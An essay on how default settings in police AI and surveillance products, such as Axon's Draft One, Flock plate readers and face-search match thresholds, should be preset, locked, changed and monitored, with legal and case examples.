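In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency*, based on public records from police departments and Axon's own material. Its main finding was that the software did not keep the model's original draft, which was lost once the officer had copied the edited text into the department's records system and closed the window.

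Axon deliberately chose not to store the drafts. EFF quotes one of the company's product managers telling police that storing them would create "disclosure headaches" for them and for prosecutors. American prosecutors have to hand certain evidence to the defence, and that could include a stored draft that differs from the signed report.

When a company's software writes the first account of an incident, it is unclear how much of it the officer adopted without thinking. A rough version that an officer typed is the officer's own account. This difference weakens a milder argument for not keeping the software's drafts, which is that officers who type their own reports have never had to keep their rough versions. That argument also holds that the signed report is the officer's statement, and that the body-camera recording survives for anyone who wants to check it.

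Without the software's draft, a defence lawyer cannot tell which sentences the officer wrote. If the video contradicts the report, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can prove otherwise. Running the recording through the model again may not reproduce the draft, because the model may word it differently or Axon may have updated the model.

A supervisor who has only the final report cannot measure how much officers change the AI draft, look for officers who sign whatever it produces, or tell whether the draft was good or the officer was careless. EFF also found that departments had trouble listing which of their reports involved Draft One, so a supervisor might not know which reports to check. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, had already told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI.

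### Two laws that replaced settings with duties

Utah and California have since taken some of these choices away from agencies. Utah's SB 180 took effect in May 2025 and California's SB 524 in January 2026.

| Duty | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a written policy on AI | Yes | Yes |
| State in the report that AI helped to write it | Yes | Yes, and name the program |
| Have the officer confirm that the report is accurate | Yes | Yes, with a signature |
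| Keep the first AI draft | No | Yes, for as long as the final report |
| Record who used the AI and which recordings it used | No | Yes |

Police in both states must therefore disclose their use of AI. The two laws differ most on whether the first draft must be kept. Utah departments can comply using software that deletes it, but California departments must save it, so they could not lawfully use Draft One as EFF described it in 2025 without some way of saving the first draft. California's requirement does not guarantee that the software saves drafts for agencies in other states.

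Neither law specifies which offences an officer may use AI for, or how much of a draft the officer has to change, so those remain settings. A California officer can lawfully sign an unaltered AI account of a serious felony if the agency allows it, the officer has reviewed the account, and the notice and records are in place.

### Settings to inventory in any police AI product

Based on the pilot, Mountain View's police recommended naming a system auditor before a complex product goes live and checking every permission and log against city policy. An agency can put this advice into practice by keeping an inventory of settings. For each setting, it should record the current value, the value the product came with, who can change it (including the vendor), and where the system logs changes.

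Alert settings are easy to overlook because agencies often get their hot lists from someone else. The FBI's national crime database supplies lists of stolen cars, missing people, and people wanted for immigration violations. When EFF asked agencies for their Flock settings, it found that some had the immigration list enabled, while others used the FBI's lists with that one disabled. This checkbox on a settings page can determine whether a patrol officer stops a car.

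| Setting | What to find out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Which outside agencies can search the data, singly or through a pool, and whether the system approves requests automatically | Compare the list of agencies that searched last month with the list the agency approved |
| Retention | How long the system keeps each kind of record, including AI drafts, and what it deletes without asking | Look for a record one day older than the limit, and for the first draft of a recent report |
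| Logging | Whether the system records searches, changes to settings and uses of AI, and how long it keeps those logs | Change a harmless setting and find the entry |
| Disclosure | Whether a report, alert or match carries a notice that software produced it, and whether the notice survives copying into another system | Read a finished case file as a defence lawyer would receive it |
| Scope of use | Which offences, staff and purposes the system allows, and whether it blocks the rest or only asks for a reason | Try a prohibited use from a test account |
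| Alerts | Which lists trigger an alert, who maintains them and who receives the alert | Print the enabled lists and have a named person approve each one |

For the sharing check, the agency should also ask the vendor to search its internal logs, because the log that Los Altos could see listed outside searches but did not show whether they had reached the city's cameras. It should also repeat the inventory after every software update, since Palo Alto's police attribute their exposure to a feature introduced after their written rules.

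## Deciding what to preset, what to ask and what to lock

Once an agency has an inventory of its settings, the agency or the vendor has to decide what value to preset for each one, whether to make the user choose instead, and whether to lock the value so that nobody can change it.

### Six designs for one setting

Rekognition's match threshold makes a good test case because Amazon recommended about 80 per cent for holiday photographs but 99 per cent for police searches. Amazon could have handled the threshold in at least six ways.

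The simplest approach is to preset the value that most customers would want, which is 80 if most of them sort photographs. This saves the most people the trouble of changing it. Courts do something similar when a contract has a gap, by supplying the term that most parties would have agreed to. Kesan and Shah (2006), in *Setting Software Defaults*, apply the same idea to software, but make exceptions when users lack information or when the default harms outsiders. Presetting the majority's choice works for a ringtone, where a bad value annoys only the phone's owner, but it fails when people with different needs also keep the default, as a police force might have kept 80.

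Amazon could instead have preset 99 as a protective default. The classic argument for caution comes from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. If a programmer forgets a rule in such a system, it turns away someone who should get in, and that person complains. If the system instead admits everyone except those on a list, a forgotten exception lets in someone who should stay out, and nothing looks wrong.

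This argument suits data sharing better than match thresholds. An officer knows when the system blocks a search. But a strict threshold only produces more empty lists, so one that is too strict can go unnoticed for years, as can one that is too loose. A vendor could reduce this problem by reporting how many faces fell just short of the threshold, without showing them. A protective default also slows legitimate users down, and it fails if they have a reason to override it and can easily do so.

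A penalty default is one that the better-informed party dislikes and has to speak up to escape. The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner named it in 1989. One of their examples was an English case of 1854 about a mill that stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late. Under the rule from that case, the carrier does not pay for losses it could not have foreseen. A customer with an unusual amount at stake therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

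Amazon did not know why each customer was searching. If the default had been 99, photo services would soon have noticed that they were losing correct matches and would have had a reason to ask for 80. A police force would have had to ask only if it wanted to go below Amazon's advice, which is when Amazon needed to hear from it. But this works only if customers must declare the purpose of a search to get a lower value, because Amazon would not learn the purpose if they could set 80 in their code.

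A penalty default can also prompt the vendor to disclose the product's error rates, which it knows. An agency's contract could make the vendor liable for wrongful arrests unless it has disclosed those rates for the preset threshold. But anyone who fails to speak up is stuck with a bad term.

Amazon could also have required customers to enter a threshold before running a search. The best evidence on this approach, known as active choice, comes from *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009). Until November 1997, a large American financial company gave new staff 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. About 95 per cent returned it, although the company did not punish those who didn't. The company then switched to enrolment by telephone, and anyone who never called stayed out. Three months after being hired, staff who had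 filled in the form were 28 percentage points more likely to be enrolled than staff hired a year later. The later group took about two and a half years to reach a similar pattern of saving.

The company changed other features of the plan, mostly in ways that should have made joining more attractive, so the form's true effect may have been larger. But the switch from paper to telephone may explain part of the gap. The form came in a packet with tax and employment papers that staff legally had to return, which probably explains why so few ignored it. A vendor that wants a real answer about a threshold should ask for it alongside paperwork the agency has to complete anyway.

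Carroll and colleagues also built a model of when to force a choice. In the model, people's ideal savings rates differ, opting out of the default takes effort, and some people put it off for longer than is good for them. If people have similar ideal rates and rarely procrastinate, the best default is in the middle of the range. If their ideal rates differ widely but they still rarely procrastinate, it can be better to set the default near one end, so that the people it suits worst opt out at once. If they procrastinate badly, it is best to make everyone choose.

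The model is built on the assumption that people know what is best for them. Where they don't, Carroll and colleagues prefer a well-chosen default, and they suggest splitting the decision. Employees could choose how much to save, which they understand fairly well, while the plan preset the investment fund. A face search could be split in the same way, because the agency knows which crimes it investigates and how many faces its staff can check, and the vendor knows which score corresponds to that. A hurried administrator who has to enter the score may copy the example of 70 per cent on Amazon's reference page.

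A preset profile sets several values at once for one kind of customer. A police profile might combine a threshold of 99 with a short candidate list and a filter that rejects poor photographs. Profiles work when users fall into groups that the vendor can tell apart, and the vendor has to test each profile. They fail when a group is less uniform than it looks. Police officers, for example, may be looking for a shoplifter or a lost child, so a profile for each purpose would be safer.

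Finally, Amazon could have set a fixed limit, as it did for live video. A fixed limit fits when no legitimate user needs the values it rules out. Of the six designs, it is the only one that still holds when the customer wants something else. It will occasionally block someone who has a good reason, and if the vendor picks the wrong limit, every customer has the wrong limit at once. A locked setting also may not stay locked, since a vendor that can lock it remotely can usually unlock it.

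### Harm to people who had no choice

The usual case for defaults is that they guide people without forcing them. Anyone who dislikes a default can opt out, and doing so suggests that another option suits them better. Carroll and colleagues' model also depends on this, since it counts gains and losses only for the workers who make the choice.

Settings in police systems mostly affect people outside the agency. Suppose that changing a setting gives the agency a gain g, takes effort k, and does harm h to those people. If the agency ignores the harm, it makes the change whenever g > k, but the change is worth making overall only when g > k + h. With k at 1 and h at 10, the agency would make changes with gains between 1 and 11, all of which do more harm than good. If h is zero, there are no such changes, and this reason for restricting the agency's choice no longer applies.

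Most agencies do give some weight to the harm. If an agency counts a share a of it, where a is between 0 and 1, it changes the setting when

g > k + a × h.

When *a* is 0.5, the harmful changes are those worth between 6 and 11 to the agency, a range half as wide as before. Lawsuits, audits and publicity can raise *a*. Burying the setting in a menu raises *k*, which discourages good changes as well as harmful ones. A fixed limit prevents harmful changes without depending on *a* or *k*.

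In police work, *a* is probably low. Drivers whose plates appear in another force's search seldom hear about it, and neither do people whom an analyst briefly considers as suspects and then rejects. Detroit paid compensation for Robert Williams's arrest, but the state police, whose system produced the list, did not.

Crime victims are outsiders too, and a looser setting may help them, so their interests belong in g. But victims report crimes and ask what the police are doing about them, so an agency is far more likely to hear about a missed suspect than about an innocent person on a candidate list. Its judgement of what works will therefore tend to favour looser settings, even if every officer is conscientious.

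### Four questions

A vendor or agency can choose among the six designs by asking four questions in order.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the harm fall on whoever makes the choice? | Preset what most users would want, and rarely lock it | Start from the value that protects outsiders |
| 2. Do users' needs differ? | Use profiles or an active choice | Use one value for everyone |
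| 3. Do users know enough to choose? | Ask them | Preset the value, and ask only about things they do know |
| 4. Can the harm be undone? | Let the agency change the value, and log each change | Lock the value or its range, with a procedure for exceptions |

The first question is who would bear the harm, because the answer affects how to read the others. A well-informed user with unusual needs is the best person to choose a setting when that user would bear the harm of a mistake, but when someone else would, the same knowledge may only make the user better at getting round a safeguard.

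The table gives the answers for three police settings.

| | Match threshold | Sharing outside the agency | Storage of plate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | People who resemble a suspect | Drivers | Drivers, and victims if police needed a deleted record |
| Do needs differ? | Yes, with urgency and image quality | Somewhat, with location | By case more than by agency |
| Do users know enough? | Partly: the vendor knows the scores and the agency knows its photographs | Yes, if they have read the law | Yes, if they check how old their useful records were |
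| Can the harm be undone? | A bad lead can be dropped, but an arrest cannot be taken back | No, because copies stay elsewhere | No, whether the period is too long or too short |
| Design | Police profiles, a test, and a floor with exceptions | Off, then opened to named agencies, and locked where the law forbids sharing | Short default, extensions for single cases, locked maximum |

### A match threshold with a floor

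The vendor should supply a profile for each police use, with a threshold that it is willing to defend in public. The agency should then test that threshold on its own closed cases and confirm or change it before the first real search. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024) recommends testing a system at every threshold an agency plans to use. An agency that has tested only its everyday threshold knows little about how the system performs at its emergency one.

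There should be a floor below the profiles. It would be better to write it as a false positive identification rate than as a score, because a score would not carry over between products or gallery sizes. The vendor would convert the rate into a score for each customer's gallery, and would have to redo the conversion whenever the algorithm changed or the gallery grew a lot.

An officer could go below the floor only with a second person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this where it is practical, and compare it with a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the right command. Requiring two people means that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open the system. Their glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that somebody must follow before gaining access, and they explain that it discourages abuse by creating an opening for human judgement. Phoning a duty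 inspector who has to write down why the search can't wait would be a stronger prescript than typing "urgent" into a box.

The approval should cover one search and then lapse. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit as its example of a fail-safe default, since people outside can't come in through it and people inside may use it only in an emergency. If staff prop the exit open every afternoon, it no longer keeps people out, and an approval that never lapsed would undermine a default in the same way.

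### Sharing as a list of permissions

Sharing is the easiest of the three settings to decide. The harm falls on drivers, and nobody can take back a record that another agency has copied. The agency also knows the relevant facts, because its lawyers can read the state's rules on who may have the data. So the factory setting should be no sharing.

Mountain View's statewide lookup did the opposite by admitting every agency in a pool. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, the city would instead admit only agencies it had listed by name. If it forgot one, that agency's officers would have their searches refused and ask for access, and a phone call would fix the omission. Mountain View's actual mistake lasted until a newspaper asked for the records.

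Another of their principles, complete mediation, is that the system should check every access for authority and be wary of relying on an earlier check. Under Flock's arrangement, one approval lets another agency's officers keep searching indefinitely. If approvals expired after a year, somebody would have to look at the list again. Each new approval could also require both the police administrator and a city lawyer to sign off, instead of the single click that was enough in Mountain View.

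Where the law already forbids a kind of sharing, a fixed limit takes no legitimate option away from the agency. Flock's block on sharing between California and other states is therefore easier to justify than a locked match threshold would be. Sharing within a state needs more judgement. A force beside a motorway may have good reason to work with fifty others, and actively choosing each partner would suit it better than a profile.

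### Storage, where delay and deletion both do harm

Nobody can undo a search that revealed where somebody sleeps or worships, or recover a deleted record that would have identified a killer. Both mistakes are permanent, so the fourth question does not settle the matter.

The need to keep records of drivers' movements varies mainly from case to case, and very little from one ordinary day's traffic to the next. So it makes sense to delete most records quickly and let detectives preserve those that belong to a case, as Flock's new seven-day default does. An agency can check whether seven days is right for it by listing last year's searches that produced useful evidence and noting how old each record was. If almost all were under a week old, keeping records longer would add little useful evidence. If a tenth were older, the agency has to decide whether those cases justify keeping every driver's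 movements for longer.

A locked maximum, preferably one set by a legislature or council, would stop an agency from extending the period a little after every difficult case. The agency should still be free to choose a shorter period.

For the first drafts of AI-written police reports, the harm comes from deletion, so the default should be to keep them, with a locked minimum retention period. California's SB 524 requires roughly this.

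### The case for leaving it to the agency

Police forces have reasonable arguments against locked settings. They see the photographs and know the cases, and the vendor usually doesn't. Officials in Washington County and Michigan had sensible reasons for wanting to see more faces.

A lock can also fail in an emergency. If police are searching for an armed man and the software hides every face that scores below a certain threshold, an officer may have to wait for the vendor's support desk to open. A senior officer on duty should therefore be able to grant an exception without the vendor.

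Image quality is the hardest problem in choosing a single threshold for face recognition. A threshold that rarely misses anyone in a portrait may miss nearly everyone in blurred stills from a shop's camera, which makes a detective think the product has stopped working.

An empty list may also be the right result. A blurred still contains less information about whose face it shows, and lowering the threshold lengthens the list of people who might fit without restoring any of that information. A longer list is useful if the police have other facts to narrow it, such as the names of everyone with a key to the building. In Robert Williams's case they had almost none, and an empty list would have been better. The disagreement is partly about how often investigators have such facts, which an agency could find out from its own files.

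No one has good evidence for a universal value either. For *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) interviewed police, campaigners and company executives for the research organisation RAND. They reported that nobody had measured the benefits of police face recognition and weighed them against the risks, and they listed the lack of common practice on thresholds and image quality among the concerns. They declined to recommend specific policies because the research was likely to change. That is a fair reason not to lock a number for ten years, but it gives little reason to trust an untested number that an agency picked for itself.

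There is also a democratic objection to letting vendors lock settings, because a private company then decides how a public police force works, and voters can't remove the company's managers. Having a council or legislature set the limit, which the vendor then builds in, answers this objection better than relying on the vendor's good intentions.

These arguments are strong for match thresholds, where the right value depends on facts that agencies have. They support a floor with exceptions rather than a single locked value. They are much weaker for out-of-state sharing in California, because the law applies however well a detective knows the case.

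### Legal duties on defaults

European law already regulates some defaults in police systems, though most of the newer duties have yet to take effect.

| Law | Duty | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive (EU) 2016/680, Article 20 | By default, process only the personal data that each purpose needs | Police in EU countries, through national law | National laws due by 6 May 2018 |
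| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 57 | The same | UK police | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Supply instructions for use, and design the system so that people can oversee it | Makers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for new systems, 2 August 2030 for older ones that police use |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Follow the instructions, and assign competent people to oversee the system | Organisations that use those systems | The same |
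| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Supply products with a secure default configuration | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 December 2027 |

The police data protection duty applies most directly to sharing and storage. *Article 20 Data protection by design and by default* covers how much data the police collect, how far they process it, how long they keep it and who can see it. It also requires that, by default, personal data should not be open to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". Section 57 of the British act, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), is almost identical but refers to "an individual's intervention". This wording is looser because it could cover an administrator who clicks a button, while the European wording more naturally means the person the data describe.

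A statewide lookup like Mountain View's would be hard to defend under either text, since the city's own list of partners showed that it didn't need to admit the more than 250 others. But these laws don't bind American police. They also apply to the police force, not the company that chose the factory setting, so a British force can be at fault for a default it never noticed.

For face recognition, the AI Act goes further. Article 13 requires the maker to describe the system's accuracy and limits in the instructions, and Article 14 requires it to design the system for human oversight, which includes making overseers aware of automation bias. Article 26(1) requires the organisation using the system to take measures to follow those instructions, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets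 out. These rules could turn a vendor's advice into a duty. If Rekognition's instructions for police specified a 99 per cent threshold, a European force that used no threshold would have to explain how it was complying. The duty would achieve little if the instructions allowed any value.

Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate. Under Article 26(10), police searching recorded footage for a particular suspect need approval from a court or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, according to activeMind.legal. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which is what the Detroit detective was trying to do. The same paragraph forbids police to make a decision that has an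 adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, as 2 December 2027. A system on the market by then can stay in use without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the deadline for the EU's own large databases is the end of 2030. A police force that buys a face search product in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before these rules apply.

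The act also treats only certain law enforcement uses as high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Using a camera to read number plates and compare them with a list probably isn't one of them, so the most serious sharing problem described here would fall outside these duties even in Europe.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires makers to supply products with a secure default configuration and a way to reset to it, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. "Secure" here concerns attackers and unauthorised access, so a face search that returns 243 candidates for every blurred photograph could still be secure.

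None of these laws sets a match threshold, a candidate list length or a number of days for storing plates. The data protection rules let the police judge what is necessary, subject to oversight by regulators and courts. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't define that level for a search of 19 million faces. Someone in the police force or the company still has to pick these numbers, and in most cases no outsider has to approve them before the first search.

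## Keeping a safe setting in place

An agency can test a threshold carefully, choose a good one and lose it within weeks. British police did roughly that in 2024.

### The Police National Database reversal

In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the face search on the Police National Database was biased. A test by the National Physical Laboratory had found it more likely to return wrong faces in searches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher match threshold, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed its order the next month, according to Liberty Investigates, whose reporters saw the council's documents.

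The loss of possible matches was easy to notice. Police ran about 250,000 searches in 2024, or nearly 21,000 a month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. At that rate, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches that produced a face from about 11,700 a month to 2,900. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change had greatly reduced the bias, but recorded the complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". That may have been true, since the stricter setting probably hid some correct matches when photographs were blurred. To know how many, the council needed a count of correct identifications before and after the change, and Liberty Investigates reports no such count.

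The current threshold is secret, but it looks loose. Police ran 291,341 searches of recorded images in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. These figures come from CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), in which a company that sells face comparison software summarises a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. A strict threshold that returned a face in 14 per cent of searches is unlikely to have been in force that year. While the threshold stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the rise from 56 to 74 per cent came from a looser threshold, a bigger gallery, better photographs or a different way of counting.

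The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, but police are not using it yet. In December 2025 the department expected it to be in use during 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, now says forces will get it "from next year" and gives no threshold. The department describes the new algorithm as free of bias, but its own test found no significant difference between groups at some settings and not at others. If the new algorithm also produces fewer leads at the settings without a significant difference, forces will have the same reason to complain.

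### Testing the police argument

Forces argued that the looser setting was safe because trained staff review every result. The Home Office agreed, and its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reported that the police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias. According to the council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search as of November 2025. The elected commissioners who oversee forces in England and Wales attributed this more to "luck" than to design.

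On 8 January 2026, five weeks after the commissioners' statement, police arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton for the Milton Keynes burglary. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, lists the warning signs that officers missed: the distance, Choudhury's lack of convictions, and a database photograph more than four years old. Choudhury, who was 26 and had a beard, told Wilding and Booth (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*) that the man in the footage looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. He also offered the arresting officers evidence of his work meetings in Southampton that day.

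These details come from Choudhury, who is claiming damages, and his solicitor. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, the claim covers false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, citing its officers' own comparison of the images.

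That defence weakens the argument that review makes a loose setting safe, because the review took place and the wrong man was still detained. An officer's comparison, like a lineup held after a face search, partly repeats the comparison the software has already made. Asking where Choudhury had been that day would have been a different kind of check. The case is weaker evidence about the threshold, because his similarity score is not public and a stricter setting might still have returned him.

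A single arrest also doesn't show how often review fails. The inspectors found that some officers made too few checks. They also found that forces did not always record their use of the technology, which makes the council's count of zero wrongful arrests less reassuring. People who are arrested may not know that software picked them out. Choudhury found out only after he complained.

A rough calculation shows how accurate the reviewers would have to be. Suppose the right person could be found in every search that returned a face at the strict threshold, which was 14 per cent of searches, and in no others. If 74 per cent of all searches returned faces, then 60 per cent, about 175,000 a year, would return only wrong ones. Even if reviewers rejected every face in 99 per cent of those searches, about 1,750 a year would still put an innocent person forward as a possible suspect. The true number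 could be much lower, because the strict threshold probably missed some right faces. But 99 per cent is a demanding standard, and the untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment fell well short of it.

The looser setting also gives the reviewers more work. They would have about 110 searches with results to check each day if 14 per cent of searches returned a face, and about 590 if 74 per cent did.

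### Why the stricter setting slipped

Implied endorsement, cognitive bias and effort can hold a default in place only while nobody with power gains from changing it. In 2024 the police forces wanted the old threshold back, and each of the three either helped them or was too weak to stop them. Officers were used to the old setting, so the new one felt like a loss. The council had endorsed the new one, but its members are the chiefs whose forces were complaining. Reversing the change took little effort because a single decision could reset the threshold for everybody.

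Lauren Willis, the law professor who expected a default against web tracking to fail, described a similar problem with bank overdrafts in *When Nudges Fail* (2013). In 2010 US regulators barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. If customers did nothing, the bank would decline the transaction and charge no fee. Banks made a lot of money from these fees, so they tried to persuade customers to opt in. They presented overdraft cover as something the customer was about to lose, recommended keeping it, and made opting in easy. The customers who paid the most in fees were especially likely to opt in, so the default did not protect many of the people it was meant for.

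Willis concluded that a protective default will not stay in place when motivated firms oppose it and have access to the people deciding, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. A default against web tracking has the same weakness, because a website can ask for consent on every visit and needs the visitor to agree only once.

All four conditions held for the police database. Police forces disliked the higher threshold and had direct access to the council. A similarity score is hard to interpret, and the council had no settled view of how many missed suspects were worth one false match. The forces also had an easier task than the banks, which had to persuade their customers one at a time.

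People may leave a default out of ignorance, even without a sales campaign. In *Rethinking Nudge* (2021), the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar distinguish the effort of switching from the effort of finding out whether switching is a good idea. When finding out is hard, people may keep the default, but they may also switch without finding out, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call uninformed opt-out.

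An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. A police force thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a looser threshold would bring mostly useful leads, worth 10 to the force, and a 0.4 chance that it would bring mostly wrong ones, costing it 5. Keeping the strict threshold is worth 0. Loosening it without checking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

If the force first studies its old cases, at a cost of i, it will loosen the threshold only if that helps, so this option is worth 0.6 × 10 − i, or 6 − i. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. If it costs more, the force loosens the threshold without checking, but a force that put the chance of useful leads at only 0.2 would keep the strict threshold. The same cost of checking thus makes the default slippery for the first force and sticky for the second.

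The loss of 5 covers only the harm that wrong leads do to the force. Suppose the force also had to bear the harm to innocent people, which raises the loss to 20. Loosening the threshold without checking would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the force would benefit from checking first if the burden of doing so were below 6. Making an agency answer for outsiders' losses therefore discourages bad changes and gives the agency a reason to find out which changes are bad.

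The 2024 reversal looks like an uninformed opt-out. Forces could easily see that searches were coming back empty, but working out how many of the faces no longer returned were correct matches would have taken months of casework. The council reversed its order within weeks.

### Six safeguards

An agency first has to decide who may change the setting. Whoever approves a looser value should answer for wrongful arrests as well as unsolved cases, so the approval should not come only from the people asking for the change. For the national database, police forces could propose a threshold and someone independent, such as the Forensic Science Regulator, could approve it. The agency also has to count the vendor among those who can change the setting, since Flock could switch its customers' sharing settings on and off.

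Anyone who asks for a change should give reasons in writing. The request should say which searches the change is for, how many correct identifications the current setting has prevented, and how many extra false results to expect in each group. Saying only that the current setting produces fewer leads would not be enough. If nobody has those figures, the next step is to collect them.

Exceptions should expire, returning the setting to the safer value. The council's reversal had no reported end date, and the replacement algorithm that was supposed to deal with the bias has since been delayed from 2026 to 2027. If the looser threshold had lapsed every 90 days, somebody would have had to renew it about eight times between October 2024 and November 2026, each time with newer evidence of bias available. A protective change should instead stay in force long enough for cases to finish, perhaps six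 months, unless it is causing serious harm, because a one-month trial can measure only how many results disappear.

The agency should tell a regulator before the change takes effect, so that the regulator can at least ask for the missing count. Promises to keep regulators informed have not worked well. In January 2014 Alastair MacGregor, then the UK's biometrics commissioner, heard that police planned to make custody photographs searchable and asked them to keep him informed. Three months later, Wilding reports, he learned that they had already uploaded 12 million images and that the search had gone live five days earlier. Something similar happened with the 2024 decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, some 14 months after the police chiefs. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory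 facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The system should log every value it uses, with a separate entry for each search that records the threshold, list length, photo filter, algorithm version and operator. A single record of the official setting would not show that a unit had been working around it. The government already publishes something like this for live cameras. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives the threshold, watchlist size, number of faces seen and number of wrong alerts for each deployment at Holyhead. During three days in November, the cameras detected 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. Publishing the threshold evidently did not make the cameras unusable, which weakens any general case for hiding the national database's threshold.

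Finally, the agency needs rules for how people may opt out. Ian Ayres calls these "altering rules" in *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012). Some altering rules deliberately make a default harder to leave because leaving it would hurt third parties. Others reduce mistakes by making sure that people who leave the default understand what they are doing. Under Ayres's "train-and-test" rules, for example, people must learn the consequences of opting out and then show that they understand them.

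A police system could test administrators on one screen before letting them lower the threshold. The screen would show how each value would have performed on last year's closed cases, and administrators would have to enter the correct number of extra false results for, say, Black women before they could continue. This directly addresses uninformed opt-out, unlike a long form that teaches nothing. Administrators could start copying one another's answers, so the system should recalculate the figures for each request. In emergencies, such as a missing child, it should let them change the threshold quickly and take the test the next day.

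### What to monitor

Change control catches decisions people make openly, but a setting can lose its protective effect even when its value stays the same. Checking four figures monthly would reveal most problems.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What drift looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Share of searches with a result | Searches that return at least one face, divided by all searches | It jumps when nobody has approved a change |
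| Share confirmed | Searches in which other evidence later proved a returned face right, divided by searches with a result | It falls while the share with a result rises |
| Overrides | Searches run at any value other than the default, by unit and by direction | Exceptions become routine, or nearly all go towards looser values |
| Results by group | The figures above, split by sex, ethnicity and age together | A gap between groups widens while the overall figure stays steady |

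The share confirmed would have been the most useful figure for settling the 2024 argument. The example below uses invented figures for 1,000 searches, based on the real shares of 14 and 56 per cent.

| Setting | Searches with a result | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 140 | 100 | 71% |
| Loose, if the extra results are mostly wrong | 560 | 110 | 20% |
| Loose, if nearly half of the extra results are right | 560 | 300 | 54% |

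In the second row, police check 420 more results to identify ten more people, and the forces' complaint looks weak. In the third row, they identify 200 more people, and the council would have had a serious reason to look for a threshold in between. "Confirmed" has to mean confirmed by evidence other than the face, such as fingerprints, stolen goods or a phone's location. If an operator's agreement counted as confirmation, Choudhury's match would have been recorded as a success until the officers who came to interview him saw him.

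In small forces, the share of searches that produce results will swing widely by chance. If a national system runs 20,000 searches a month and 14 per cent produce results, that rate should stay within about half a percentage point from month to month, as long as the mix of searches doesn't change. The rate for a force with 200 searches a month could easily move five points either way, so the force should compare quarters or years, or pool its figures with those of other forces.

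Pooling matters even more for figures on particular groups. Black women, for example, are such a small share of the people police arrest that a single force might search for only a few each month. The figures should also be broken down by age. Gould points out that in the laboratory's test the false positive rate was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those over 40. Most agencies would look for bias by race and sex, so they could miss a gap that large.

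Gallery growth is the easiest kind of drift to overlook. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that the database holds over 16.5 million facial records, while other recent accounts give a figure of about 19 million. If the database grew from the lower figure to the higher, the average search would return about 15 per cent more false matches at the same threshold.

Police should no longer hold some of those photographs. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping images of people they had released without charge. Nine years later the biometrics commissioner found that forces were still keeping most custody images indefinitely, and the 2026 inspection again found photographs that forces should have deleted. The ruling has had limited effect in a system that keeps an image unless somebody removes it. The photograph that led police to Choudhury came from an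 arrest without charge, and they have now taken another photograph. An agency should therefore count the images it holds past their deletion date alongside the four figures in the table.

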